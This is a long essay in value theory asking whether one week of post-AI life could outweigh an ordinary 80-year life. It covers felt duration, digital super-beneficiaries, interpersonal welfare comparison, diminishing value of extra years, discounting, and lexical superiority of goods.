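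Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, questions whether a pain is worse just because it feels longer, if its intensity and its duration by the clock stay the same. He expects the answer to apply to pleasure too. If felt duration matters, it can't just be the sufferer's belief about how long the pain lasted, since someone in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it was five. It must be something in the experience itself, and Mogensen examines two accounts of what that could be.

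On one account, time feels slow when our thoughts run fast relative to events around us. This may be why people in car crashes and earthquakes often report that everything happened in slow motion. But Mogensen thinks a pain is no worse merely because thoughts and memories race while it lasts. If those thoughts and memories made the pain more intense, it would be worse because of its intensity rather than its duration.

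The other account is that experience consists of discrete frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more frames. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and that counting frames gives absurd results when we compare the pains of such a mind with those of a mind that has frames. Frames might still matter if we are briefly unconscious between them, because a higher frame rate could fill some of the gaps and so increase the clock time we spend conscious. If a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, this multiplies conscious time by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. To gain a factor of 4,174 this way, ordinary people would have to be conscious for only about 14 seconds of a 16-hour day.

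People who think felt time counts often appeal to simulations. In Mogensen's example, scientists record all the activity in Simone's nervous system throughout her life, then simulate it on computers at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but the same experiences occur in the same order, and Simone's copies can't tell how fast they are running. Every run may therefore seem to contain the same welfare.

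Mogensen replies that whether two runs are indistinguishable from the inside depends on which moments we compare. If we match moments by the clock, the experiences are often very different, and matching them by felt time already assumes that felt time is what matters. We also can't say that two experiences are equally bad just because some way of matching their moments hides the difference. Suppose a mind with almost no memory is in constant pain for two seconds. Every moment feels just like a moment of the same pain lasting one second, but two seconds of pain is surely worse. Another argument is that every run performs the same computation, and standard models of computation don't include time, but Mogensen takes that to be a limitation of the models.

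He does not conclude that clock time is the right measure. He says that perhaps neither kind of duration matters in itself, and admits that the intuition in favour of felt time is hard to give up. Counting clock time also has the awkward implication that slowing Simone's simulation from 80 years to 160 would double the amount of happiness she has, without her noticing a difference.

The dispute matters less if welfare includes goods such as friendship and achievement as well as pleasure. A fast mind that writes a lifetime's worth of books in a week still has the achievement of writing them. Mogensen's objections to the speed argument are therefore strongest if hedonism is true.

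### Better lives or more of them

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. They prefer it to "utility monster", Robert Nozick's name for a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose.

They describe nine routes to such efficiency, some of which do not make any individual life better. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly and live on few resources. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life, but each month of that life might be no better than ours. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Shulman and Bostrom for apparently conflating one being's greater welfare with the combined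 welfare of many. The distinction matters here because the week claim is about one person, who gains nothing from needing few resources or being easy to copy.

A larger mind could increase one person's welfare. Shulman and Bostrom don't know whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than the cost of building a bigger mind, but they think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Even if they were, the human brain might not have the best structure. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem just as aware as people with perfect sight.

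Experts disagree about how much very large capacities for welfare will matter. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. Respondents were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after its creation, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was 0%.

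These figures do not show that most respondents thought such minds were impossible. Some doubted that anyone could build them within ten years or would have a commercial reason to, and others expected welfare to grow more slowly than computing power. In support of the possibility, some pointed out that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. Some also questioned whether "1,000 times" has any meaning when the minds are so different. The sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously. Even a factor of 1,000 would be too small to support the claim about a week.

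### Do different minds share a scale?

If welfare is a single kind of feeling, two minds can be compared on one scale as long as both have that feeling. Comparison is harder on the desire theory. As Shulman and Bostrom note, multiplying all of one person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities by ten would not change any of that person's choices. So we cannot use the choices of a human and a post-AI mind to work out how many units on one scale equal one unit on the other. The same difficulty arises for a single person whose preferences change completely between an ordinary life and a post-AI one.

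John Harsanyi tried to solve this problem with extended preferences, which are preferences between living as one person and living as another, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. For example, you might prefer being an opera lover at the opera to being a football fan at a match, even if you like neither opera nor football. Harsanyi thought that people who fully understood how tastes arise would have the same extended preferences, because the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Their shared ranking would provide a common scale. Even if he was right about humans, engineered minds may not follow the same laws.

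In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2018), Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman argue that extended preferences make more sense than many critics believe, but are not a promising basis for comparing welfare. They argue that, depending on how the theory is developed, it conflicts with the ordinary view that welfare is getting what one wants, gives too few comparisons, or has other unattractive commitments. For example, if only unanimous preferences count, and two people disagree about whether it is better to be a contented human or a restless superintelligence, the theory can't rank those two lives.

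Another approach is the zero-one rule, which Daniel Hausman discussed in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). It scores every being's worst possible life 0 and its best possible life 1. Suppose the neutral level is 0.5 for both humans and post-AI minds, and an ordinary human life scores 0.75. A perfect post-AI life is then 0.5 points above neutral and the ordinary life 0.25, so the post-AI life is worth only twice as much. This ratio compares whole lives, however long, so a single post-AI week could hardly be worth 4,174 ordinary weeks.

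The rule has the strange result that a human whose life scores 0.9 counts as better off than a superintelligence whose life scores 0.8, even if the superintelligence has vastly more of everything either cares about. Hausman thought that anyone who identifies welfare with getting what one wants has to compare people this way. He found these comparisons unacceptable and took that as a reason to reject this view of welfare.

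Shulman and Bostrom make related objections to methods that give every agent's preferences equal weight. Such methods might count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind. They also ignore emotional signs of how much someone wants something, which people rely on when they compare themselves with others. Yet without a method of this kind, a desire theorist has no obvious way to say how much better off the superintelligence is.

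### Averages that depend on the unit

Uncertainty about the ratio creates a further problem. Suppose you think a post-AI week is equally likely to be worth 1 ordinary week or 10,000. The average depends on whether you treat the ordinary week or the post-AI week as the fixed unit.

| Fixed unit | Expected value of an ordinary week | Expected value of a post-AI week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week = 1 | 1 | 5,000.5 | about 5,000 |
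| Post-AI week = 1 | 0.50005 | 1 | about 2 |

If you set the value of an ordinary week at 1 unit, exchanging an ordinary life for a post-AI week means giving up 4,174 units for an expected 5,000. If you instead set the value of a post-AI week at 1 unit, you give up an expected 2,087 units for 1. The exchange looks worthwhile in the first case and terrible in the second, even though your beliefs about the ratio between the two weeks' values are the same.

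This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. In the original puzzle, you hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times as much, so you should apparently switch. But the same argument would apply if you held the other envelope. With money, we can resolve this by considering how likely each dollar amount is, but welfare has no unit like the dollar.

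The usual argument for holding the value of an ordinary week fixed is that we know it from experience, whereas we are unsure of the value of a post-AI week. If you have a dollar in your hand and a box that is equally likely to contain $1 or $10,000, you should value the box at about $5,000. It would be silly to fix the box's value and let the dollar's value vary instead. This argument is convincing when we are unsure what a post-AI week would contain. It also has some force in the dispute over felt time, because felt time and clock time roughly agree for an ordinary human, so an ordinary week naturally gets the same value whichever one counts.

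The reply is that we may also be unsure what welfare is, which makes the value of an ordinary week uncertain too. Suppose the post-AI week consists of solitary, engineered bliss. On one theory, the friendships and work of an ordinary week are worth just as much. On another, only pleasure counts and the bliss is worth 10,000 ordinary weeks. If you came to accept the second theory, you might conclude that bliss was worth far more than you had thought, or that bliss was worth what you had always thought and friendship and work were worth almost nothing. The ratio is 10,000 either way. Suppose you split the change evenly, so that the second theory makes bliss worth 100 times more and an ordinary week worth 100 times less. If you give the two theories equal weight, the average value of the bliss is then 100 times that of an ordinary week.

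A post-AI person could use the same argument from experience to treat the value of their own week as fixed, and would get a ratio of 2. So an expected ratio of 5,000 depends on having a good reason to treat the value of the ordinary week as fixed instead. That reason is strong if we are uncertain about technology, but weak if we are uncertain about the nature of welfare.

### Does value level off?

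People in a post-AI world might have far more energy and computing power than people have now, but this would make their lives better only if welfare kept rising with resources. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask similarly how the value of a whole future depends on its resources. On what they call linear views, twice the resources can produce about twice the value. On bounded views, value has an upper limit, regardless of resources.

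One reason to accept a ceiling is that linear views favour reckless gambles like those Beckstead and Thomas describe. On a linear view, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future across billions of galaxies and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people in and around our solar system.

But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many bounded views are linear in practice. If the upper limit on value applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a curve that eventually flattens is still almost straight over so small a range.

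This argument does not apply to one person's welfare, because other civilisations add nothing to that person's welfare. A single life could cover much of the curve, including the part where it flattens. If there is a ceiling on how good a week can be, the week claim can be true only if an average ordinary week is below 0.024% of that ceiling.

Even without a ceiling, welfare could also rise too slowly to reach the threshold. Suppose each doubling of a person's resources adds as much welfare to their week as an average ordinary week contains. Reaching the threshold would then take 4,173 doublings. Going from the resources of one star to those of all 10<sup>22</sup> stars that MacAskill and Moorhouse count in the affectable universe takes only about 73 doublings.

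Using the resources to run a mind faster could avoid this problem. Shulman and Bostrom expect hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to a mind's speed at first, and faster only as speeds approach the limits of technology. If 4,174 times the speed is still well below those limits, a mind with about 4,174 times the hardware would experience 80 years a week, though a hedonist who counts clock time would see no gain.

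## Does value keep adding up over a very long life?

On the additive view, the welfare in a life is the sum of the welfare in its parts. A good year is worth as much at age 900 as at 30, and a life twice as long at the same quality contains twice as much welfare. Those who reject this view might say that later years add less than earlier ones, or that the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together. On the additive view, 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as an average person's remaining life, but on these alternatives it can be worth less than twice as much. The alternatives also affect the week claim, though not always in the same direction.

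### Adding up the years

Bostrom derives the figure of 1,400 years from an assumption about death rates. In developed countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If medicine kept everyone's risk at that level for life, life expectancy would be 1 divided by the yearly risk. That is about 1,400 years at 0.07%, 2,000 at 0.05% and 1,250 at 0.08%. Bostrom compares this with 40 years, which is roughly what the average person alive today has left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. On the additive view, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, if their quality is the same.

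He calls the estimate conservative, because advanced AI might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides, and because people might one day keep backup copies of their minds. The estimate is also an average, and individual lives would vary widely in length. With a constant risk of death, about 6% of people would die within 80 years and half within about 970, while more than a third would live past 1,400.

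Adam Zerner assumes a far longer life in *How much should we value life?*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. In the short version of his calculation, a 10% chance of living 100,000 years gives an expected 10,000 years. In the longer version, he estimates a 90% chance of surviving until superintelligent machines arrive and a 60% chance that the result is good, which gives 54,000 expected years. He values each of these years at $500,000, compared with $200,000 for a year of life now. The total is $27 billion, compared with the roughly $10 million he takes to be the usual figure for a life.

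Better years multiply this total by only 2.5. Most of the rest comes from the 100,000 years, a number Zerner found very hard to choose. He notes that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of living 10 billion years would give an expected 10 million years. If he had assumed trillions of years, the same method would justify almost any sacrifice for a slightly better chance of surviving until then. His other estimates hardly matter, because none could plausibly vary by so many orders of magnitude.

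None of this supports the week claim. Zerner's prices make a post-AI week worth 2.5 ordinary ones. He suspects that 100 or more is closer to the truth, but even 100 is well below the 4,174 that the claim requires.

The philosopher Richard Kraut argues that value keeps adding up in his chapter *Well-Being and Time*. He holds that the goods that make up well-being do not lose value over time, and that no period of life inherently counts for less than another. He judges a whole life by adding up the good and subtracting the bad. He also agrees with Plato that we should want to possess the good forever.

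An invented case makes it plausible that value keeps adding up over a very long life. Suppose a woman who thinks she is 40 learns that she is really 900 and has forgotten the first 860 years. Over the next decade, she will still have the health, friends and work she expected. The discovery doesn't seem to make that decade worth less to her.

### Do later years add less?

Bostrom doubts that most people's preferences fit the additive view. Ten more years seem to matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. He also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, and that a bonus of $10,000 for heads might not change their minds. Both examples suggest that each further year adds less value than the one before, a pattern called diminishing marginal value.

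His main model of this uses a power function. If x is the number of quality-adjusted years ahead, their value is:

u(x) = x<sup>1 − γ</sup> ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, every year counts equally, and the larger γ is, the less later years add. Health economists who have fitted this function to data on how people value length of life typically find an exponent between 0.65 and 0.85, which puts γ between 0.15 and 0.35. Bostrom uses 0.26 as a middle value. With that γ, doubling the length of a life multiplies its value by 2<sup>0.74</sup>, or about 1.67, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of heads before accepting the coin toss.

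As a check, he also tries an exponential function:

u(x) = (1 − e<sup>−κx</sup>) ÷ κ

With this function, value approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ κ. Bostrom sets κ at about 0.004, so no life, however long, can be worth more than about 250 years at full value. He reports that power functions usually fit the data better.

The table applies both functions to 1,400 years and 40 years of equal quality. These ratios are not Bostrom's own results. He discounts future years before applying either function, which the table does not do, and he does not use a κ of 0.02.

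| How years count | Value of 1,400 years, relative to 40 |
|---|---|
| All equally | 35 |
| Power function, γ = 0.15 | 21 |
| Power function, γ = 0.26 | 14 |
| Power function, γ = 0.35 | 10 |
| Exponential function, κ = 0.004 | 6.7 |
| Exponential function, κ = 0.02 | 1.8 |

We can't determine which of these ratios is right from evidence about decades of life. If a survey found that people value 40 years 1.67 times as much as 20, both the power function with γ at 0.26 and the exponential function with κ at 0.02 would fit that answer. But for 1,400 years compared with 40, the power function gives a ratio of 14 and the exponential function gives 1.8.

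Bostrom's value for κ also depends on the length of life he used to set it. He chose κ so that the two functions would imply the same risk aversion at about 65 years, which is what a post-AI life of twice the present quality comes to after discounting. If he had matched them at 1,400 undiscounted years, κ would be about 0.0002, and the ratio would be 31 instead of 6.7. In his introduction to the paper's online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

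People's answers about the value of extra decades may also depend on facts that would no longer hold in a very long life. Someone who cares little about the years from 80 to 100 may be thinking of illness, or of friends who will have died by then. People who have planned for a career, children and retirement may never have considered what they would do with a fourth century.

Most of the transhumanists Sandberg spoke to at coffee breaks would accept no more than about a 10% risk of death to become posthuman. Even the health economists' highest estimate of γ is too low to account for this caution. If a person with 40 years left would accept at most that risk for about 1,400 years of equal quality, their γ must be about 0.97. If they expect the posthuman years to be better than ordinary ones, it must be higher still.

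Another question is whether the function should count a person's whole life or only the years ahead. If it counts the whole life, the woman who turns out to be 900 has to conclude that her next decade is worth less than half what she thought (with γ at 0.26). Bostrom avoids this by counting only the years ahead, but then the same decade changes in value as she gets closer to it. The last ten years of a 1,400-year life add little when she is at the start of it, but when they are all she has left, the function gives them the high value of a first decade.

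It would be strange if welfare worked that way, but such an attitude to risk is understandable. Bostrom says the preference can be seen as a form of risk aversion. If so, people may refuse the coin toss even though each later year would be just as good for them as an earlier one.

### What a curve does to the week claim

These functions don't change whether a post-AI week on its own is worth more than an ordinary life, because both always give a larger total of welfare a higher value. A week with 5,000 times the welfare of an average ordinary week is still worth more than a life of 4,174 average ordinary weeks, and a week with 4,000 times as much is still worth less.

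The result changes if the week comes at the end of a life. If someone has already lived 80 ordinary years and γ is 0.26, a post-AI week has to contain about 6,500 times the welfare of an ordinary week to add as much value as those 80 years did. If they have instead lived 1,000 years of ordinary quality, the week has to contain about 11,200 times the welfare of an ordinary week to add the value of one 80-year life.

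If κ is 0.02, an 80-year life already has about 80% of the greatest value any life can have, so nothing that happens afterwards, including a week of any quality, can add as much again. Anyone who finds this too pessimistic has a reason to reject that value of κ, or to doubt that one function can cover both the length and the quality of a life.

### Caring less about distant years

A person can accept that every year of their life would be equally good and still care less about the distant ones. Economists call this pure time preference. It is separate from the worry that we may not live to enjoy later years, which Bostrom already includes as a risk of death. If the yearly risk of death is m and a person discounts the future at a rate of ρ a year, the value of their remaining life, in years of life now, is:

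1 ÷ (m + ρ)

For someone with a life expectancy of 40 years, m is 0.025. At a discount rate of 3%, Bostrom's middle value, their remaining life is worth 18.2 years now, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6. Discounting therefore reduces the ratio between the two from 35 to about 1.8. The ratio is about 2.5 at a rate of 1.5% and about 1.5 at 5%.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless life would be worth only 33.3 years now. Discounting therefore solves the problem with Zerner's calculation, because the result barely changes whether he assumes 100,000 years or 100 trillion. Someone who sees no reason to care less about being 100 may still hesitate to let their decisions depend on their trillionth year, which could be a sign that they do discount. But discounting's answers being manageable isn't a reason to think they're right.

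A better argument for discounting is that people may care about their distant selves somewhat as they care about other people. The person you will be in 860 years may share few of your memories or aims. Since few people are perfect altruists, it may be reasonable to give that person less weight than the person you will be tomorrow. But this argument supports a discount based on how much you change, rather than on how much time passes. It would give you no reason to discount a century in which you changed very little, and 3% a year might be too low if you changed completely in a decade.

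The main objection to discounting is that a year's distance from some other date does not make it worse for the person living it. If welfare lost 3% of its value each year from birth, a happy year at 70 would be worth about an eighth of an equally happy one in infancy, and nobody judges a life that way. Discounting from the present avoids this, but then the value of a given year depends on when someone assesses it. A person who discounts at 3% today places almost no value on the year 2500, but will care about it as much as any other year once it arrives. We usually think a teenager who doesn't care about being 50 is making a mistake, and not caring about being 500 may be the same mistake.

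If the objection is right, a discount rate measures how much someone now cares about their future welfare, and we should leave it out when estimating how much welfare the future contains. A low ratio of 1.8 could then explain why a person would refuse to take a large risk to gain a long life, but it would not show that the long life contains only 1.8 times the welfare.

Discounting can also make the week claim easier to satisfy, because it reduces the value of an ordinary life too. At 3% a year, 80 ordinary years have a present value of about 30 years, or 1,580 weeks. A post-AI week that began today would have to be 1,580 times as good as an average ordinary week. If the week came a century from now, it would have to be about 32,000 times as good.

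### The full cup

Some people feel that seventy or eighty good years make a complete life. Bostrom describes a version of this that he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about seventy is bad, but living far past that age is not significantly better, just as there is no point in pouring more into a full cup. If a person gained nothing at all after seventy, 1,400 years of ordinary quality would be worth no more than 80. Bostrom allows that better quality would still matter on this view, but extra years would lose most of their value.

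The full cup view resembles the "fair innings" view in bioethics, associated with John Harris and Alan Williams. On the fair innings view, someone who dies young has missed out on their fair share of years, so people who have not yet had a normal lifespan should get priority for health care. If living to 500 became normal, a fair share would presumably rise to match. A longer normal lifespan would not change when a person's cup is full, because that depends on how much they gain from another year, regardless of how long others live.

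Bostrom draws a similar distinction with money. We might give $100 to a poor person rather than a rich one because the poor person would benefit more. But even if the rich person had no cash and needed a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally, we might still prefer to help the poor person because they are worse off overall. Similarly, someone who accepts the fair innings view can agree that a 90-year-old would gain as much from ten healthy years as a 30-year-old, and still give the treatment to the 30-year-old. This choice is therefore no reason to doubt the value of a long life for the person living it.

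Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the conditions that now come with it. Old people often have several illnesses at once, along with pain, loneliness, dependence on others and poor prospects, which is enough to explain why more years at 85 might not appeal to them. It does not follow that an 85-year-old with restored health would gain little from another decade, especially if their friends and family could also expect long lives. This reply depends on the person not eventually becoming bored or changing into someone else.

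### What very old patients would trade

Bostrom adds that old people often disagree with the full cup view, even in poor health. He cites *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998), as he does in his paper on posthumans. Most of the patients would give up little or no time for better health, and on average they thought a year in their current health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their current quality of life as excellent or very good, so already feeling well doesn't explain why most of the others were reluctant to give up time.

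The patients' answers varied widely. At the other extreme from the majority, 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current state. The people who would make decisions for the patients, usually spouses or adult children, expected the patients to give up more time than they actually would. About a fifth of these decision-makers were wrong by at least three months in twelve. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up slightly less time.

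The sample leaves out some of the people most likely to think they had lived long enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports that the researchers excluded patients admitted to hospice or psychiatric care and interviewed only those who were well enough. Patients with more symptoms of depression were somewhat more willing to give up time. Tsevat said his team had found a similar reluctance to trade time among patients with HIV or AIDS, and that this reluctance stayed stable as the disease progressed.

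The trade-off is also limited as evidence against the full cup view, because both options consist entirely of months after the age of 80. If every such month were worth only a tenth of a month at 40, the healthy and sick months would lose value in the same proportion, and a patient who thought 9.7 healthy months as good as twelve sick ones would still think so. The study can therefore show that these patients cared about having more time, but not how much a year at 84 is worth compared with one at 40.

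Tsevat and colleagues also report that patients who would give up less of their remaining life for better health were more likely to want resuscitation and other life-extending treatment. It would be odd for them to want it if they felt that further life added almost nothing. This is some evidence against the view that life stops adding value at seventy, but it doesn't show whether a 700th year would be worth nearly as much as a 70th.

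### The shape of a life

Every alternative to the additive view so far keeps the idea that each stretch of life has some amount of welfare, and changes only how much that welfare counts. The philosopher J. David Velleman makes a different objection in a 1991 paper, also called *Well-Being and Time*. He asks us to imagine two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and years of struggle, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a happy childhood and early triumphs, followed by disaster and a miserable end.

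Suppose two lives are equally long, but welfare rises steadily from 10 points a week to 90 in one and falls steadily from 90 to 10 in the other. Both contain the same total welfare, but Velleman expects most of us to think the rising life is better. He concludes that the value of a long period depends on its "narrative or dramatic relations" as well as on how well each moment goes.

He does not think it is enough for the good times to come last. In another of his examples, two people each have ten years of conflict in a marriage and then become content. One sees those years as wasted, and the other sees them as the foundation of their later happiness. The bad years felt as bad to both people, but for the second person they became part of something good.

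Kraut disagrees, because he thinks the story of a life matters to how well it goes only when it affects our experience. Someone whose life is improving can usually look forward with hope and look back with pride, while someone in decline may feel dread and regret. When we imagine Velleman's two lives, we may add these feelings to totals that already include them, so that the totals are no longer equal. That could explain why we prefer the rising life even if the additive view is correct. This explanation works less well for the two marriages if we stipulate that both people feel equally content at the end.

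Preferring lives that get better over time also conflicts with discounting from birth, which gives more value to a life whose best years come first. At least one of the two must be wrong as an account of how good a life is.

Even if Velleman is right, his example does not show how much shape matters, because a small bonus for the better story would decide between two lives with equal totals. To make 40 ordinary years as good as 1,400 years of the same quality, a better shape would have to be worth 34 times as much as everything else in those 40 years. That seems too much for the difference between a good story and a dull one.

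Very long lives might also lack an overall shape. With Bostrom's constant death rate, a person of any age can expect to live another 1,400 years, so there is no natural time to retire or to finish a life's work. People would nearly always die in the middle of something. Some might live a series of separate stories, each as long as an ordinary life, and the value of those stories could still add up. Others might have one long story, and it isn't obvious that doubling its length would double its value.

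The difficulty for the week claim is that a week's contribution would depend on the rest of the life. Suppose a scientist's ordinary life contains 4,174 points of welfare, and she spent decades of it trying and failing to answer one question. In a post-AI week, she learns the answer and discovers that her failed attempts led other people to it. The week contains 1,000 points of welfare. If making those decades part of a success is worth another 3,500, the week adds 4,500 points, more than her ordinary life contained.

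However, those 3,500 points depend on her earlier life. A person with no such question to settle would gain only 1,000 points from an equally pleasant week. Another scientist might learn in that week that a machine could have answered the question in an afternoon, and feel that the decades spent on it were wasted. If the shape of a life matters this much, the value of a week of post-AI life depends on whose week it is and what came before it.

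On a more radical view, only whole lives go well or badly for people, and there is no fact about how well someone is doing in a particular week. We could still ask whether a post-AI life is better than an ordinary one, but the week claim would compare a life with something that has no welfare value of its own.

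## Could the two lives differ so much in kind that no exchange rate exists?

Anyone who says that a post-AI week is worth 50 ordinary weeks, or 5,000, is giving an exchange rate. Some philosophers think that certain goods differ too much in kind to have one.

There could be no exchange rate for either of two reasons. The first is lexical superiority, which means that enough of the better good outranks any amount of the lesser one. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b", however many letters follow. The second is that neither good is better than the other, although they are not equally good. Lexical superiority could make the week claim true without any arithmetic. If instead neither a post-AI week nor an ordinary life is better than the other, then the week claim and the claim that the ordinary life is better are both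 false.

### The oyster and the composer

Jeremy Bentham thought that the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. In a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, Roger Crisp (1997) illustrates this with whisky. If a single malt gives twice as intense a pleasure as a blend, a minute of drinking the malt is worth two minutes of drinking the blend. On this view, any two pleasures have an exchange rate in minutes, so even the faintest pleasure, if it lasts long enough, is worth more than the greatest.

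As Kraut (2017) describes in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of a rich human life with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and would eventually be a million times better. For instance, if a year of the oyster-like life is worth a millionth of a rich human year, that life equals the human one in value after 10<sup>12</sup> years and is a million times better after 10<sup>18</sup>.

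Crisp presents the comparison as a choice. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like. The oyster will never get bored, and its pleasure will never fade.

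On Bentham's theory, you should choose the oyster's life if it is long enough. Crisp says that many people would refuse it at any length, because Haydn's experiences seem to put his life in a completely different category. He adds that welfare theories that count goods besides pleasure face the same problem if they put all goods on a single scale.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) compares two human lives. He imagines that he could either live for another 100 years of extremely high quality, which he calls the Century of Ecstasy, or live forever in the Drab Eternity, where nothing is bad but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He believes the century would be better for him, and expects many people to agree. In his view, each day of the Drab Eternity would have the same small value for him, but no amount of that value could be as good as the century.

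The philosopher Stuart Rachels makes the bolder claim that most people who know both would prefer a month of ecstasy to any duration of muzak and potatoes. His comparison is the closest of these to the week claim, because the better life lasts only a month.

Kraut considers several ways to resist McTaggart's conclusion. An oyster has no conception of itself as something that lasts, so perhaps the goods it has at different times don't add up. Or its pleasure might stop being good for it at some point, or add less and less as its total good approaches a limit. Kraut prefers to say that human goods belong to a higher order, just as a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers. He thinks we don't need to explain why no amount of faint pleasure could outweigh a human life, because our experience of both kinds of good makes this self-evident.

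The comparison with students helps little, because we judge students by the quality of their work rather than the amount. If we judged lives that way, adding ten good years to an excellent life would make it worse if those years were below its average. The appeal to experience is more convincing for oysters than for post-AI lives, because we know what mild pleasures and human goods are like, but nobody has experienced a post-AI life.

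### Strong and weak superiority

Most goods do have an exchange rate. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. If we keep adding days to the Copenhagen holiday, that person will presumably change their mind at some point. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define two ways in which a good A could fail to be like this in relation to a good B, assuming that more of either is always better:

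- A is strongly superior to B if any amount of A, however small, is better than any amount of B.
- A is weakly superior to B if some sufficient amount of A is better than any amount of B.

The philosopher James Griffin thought it plausible that fifty years at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years at a level barely worth living. This is a claim of weak superiority, because Griffin does not say that a single day at the high level would be enough. Parfit's claim about the Century of Ecstasy is of the same kind.

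If post-AI weeks are strongly superior to ordinary weeks, the week claim is true, and would be true even if ordinary lives lasted 10,000 years. But weak superiority supports the week claim only if one post-AI week is enough to outrank any amount of ordinary life. If that takes fifty post-AI years, a single post-AI week might be worth less than an ordinary month. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that, by their definition, one unit of a weakly superior good can be worse than one unit of the inferior good.

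If value adds up, the week claim holds as long as a post-AI week is worth more than 4,174 ordinary weeks, the number in an 80-year life. This doesn't require superiority of either kind. A post-AI week worth 5,000 ordinary weeks, for example, is better than an ordinary life of 80 years but worse than one of 96. The claim that no amount of ordinary life could equal a post-AI week is therefore much stronger than the week claim requires.

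### Which life is the oyster's?

In all these examples, the lesser life is far poorer than an ordinary one. Haydn's life was about as long as an ordinary life, and all its goods were human ones. At Griffin's high level of well-being, people can have satisfying relationships, appreciate great beauty and have the chance to accomplish something. Many people have all of these now. So the examples show at most that the goods of a good ordinary life are lexically superior to an oyster's pleasures or to muzak and potatoes. They don't show that another kind of life is lexically superior to ours.

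Someone might reply that a post-AI person would see our lives as we see an oyster's. Whether this is plausible depends on why human life is so much better than the oyster's. Kraut thinks it is because many kinds of experience combine in a human life. Someone looking at a striking painting sees its colours, wonders what the figures are doing, feels several subtle emotions, and decides to look from another angle. Memories and expectations also affect how each moment feels. An ordinary human week is full of such experience, which the oyster lacks entirely. If a post-AI week had more of the same, it would differ from ours only in degree. It would need goods as new to us as music would be to an oyster to repeat the gap between the oyster and Haydn.

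Some post-AI lives might be more like the oyster's than Haydn's. A life of solitary, engineered bliss resembles floating drunk in a warm bath, though with much stronger pleasure. People who reject the oyster's life because it contains nothing but pleasure have the same reason to be wary of the engineered life.

### The spectrum argument

The main difficulty for lexical superiority is that we can usually get from the better good to the lesser one by small steps. In Parfit's example, Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is only a little below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak.

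According to the spectrum argument, such a sequence shows that a long enough drab life is better than a century of ecstasy. Here is a version with numbers.

1. Start with 100 years of ecstasy. Compare them with 200 years in which the quality of life is 1% lower. The longer life seems better, since it loses almost nothing in quality and lasts twice as long.
2. Now compare those 200 years with 400 years in which the quality is 1% lower again. The longer life again seems better.
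3. Keep going in the same way. After 459 steps, the quality of life is less than 1% of what it was at the start, and the life lasts about 10<sup>140</sup> years.
4. "Better than" is transitive, which means that if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z. So the last life is better than the century of ecstasy.

If doubling the length does not seem enough to make up for the lower quality, we can multiply it by a thousand or a million at each step.

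Parfit's *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) gives another version of this argument. It starts with one of the best lives an adult could live. Each step makes the life much longer but slightly lowers its quality, until the last life is immensely long but has only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. Parfit thinks we should reject the conclusion that this last life is better than the first, so he has to explain where the argument goes wrong.

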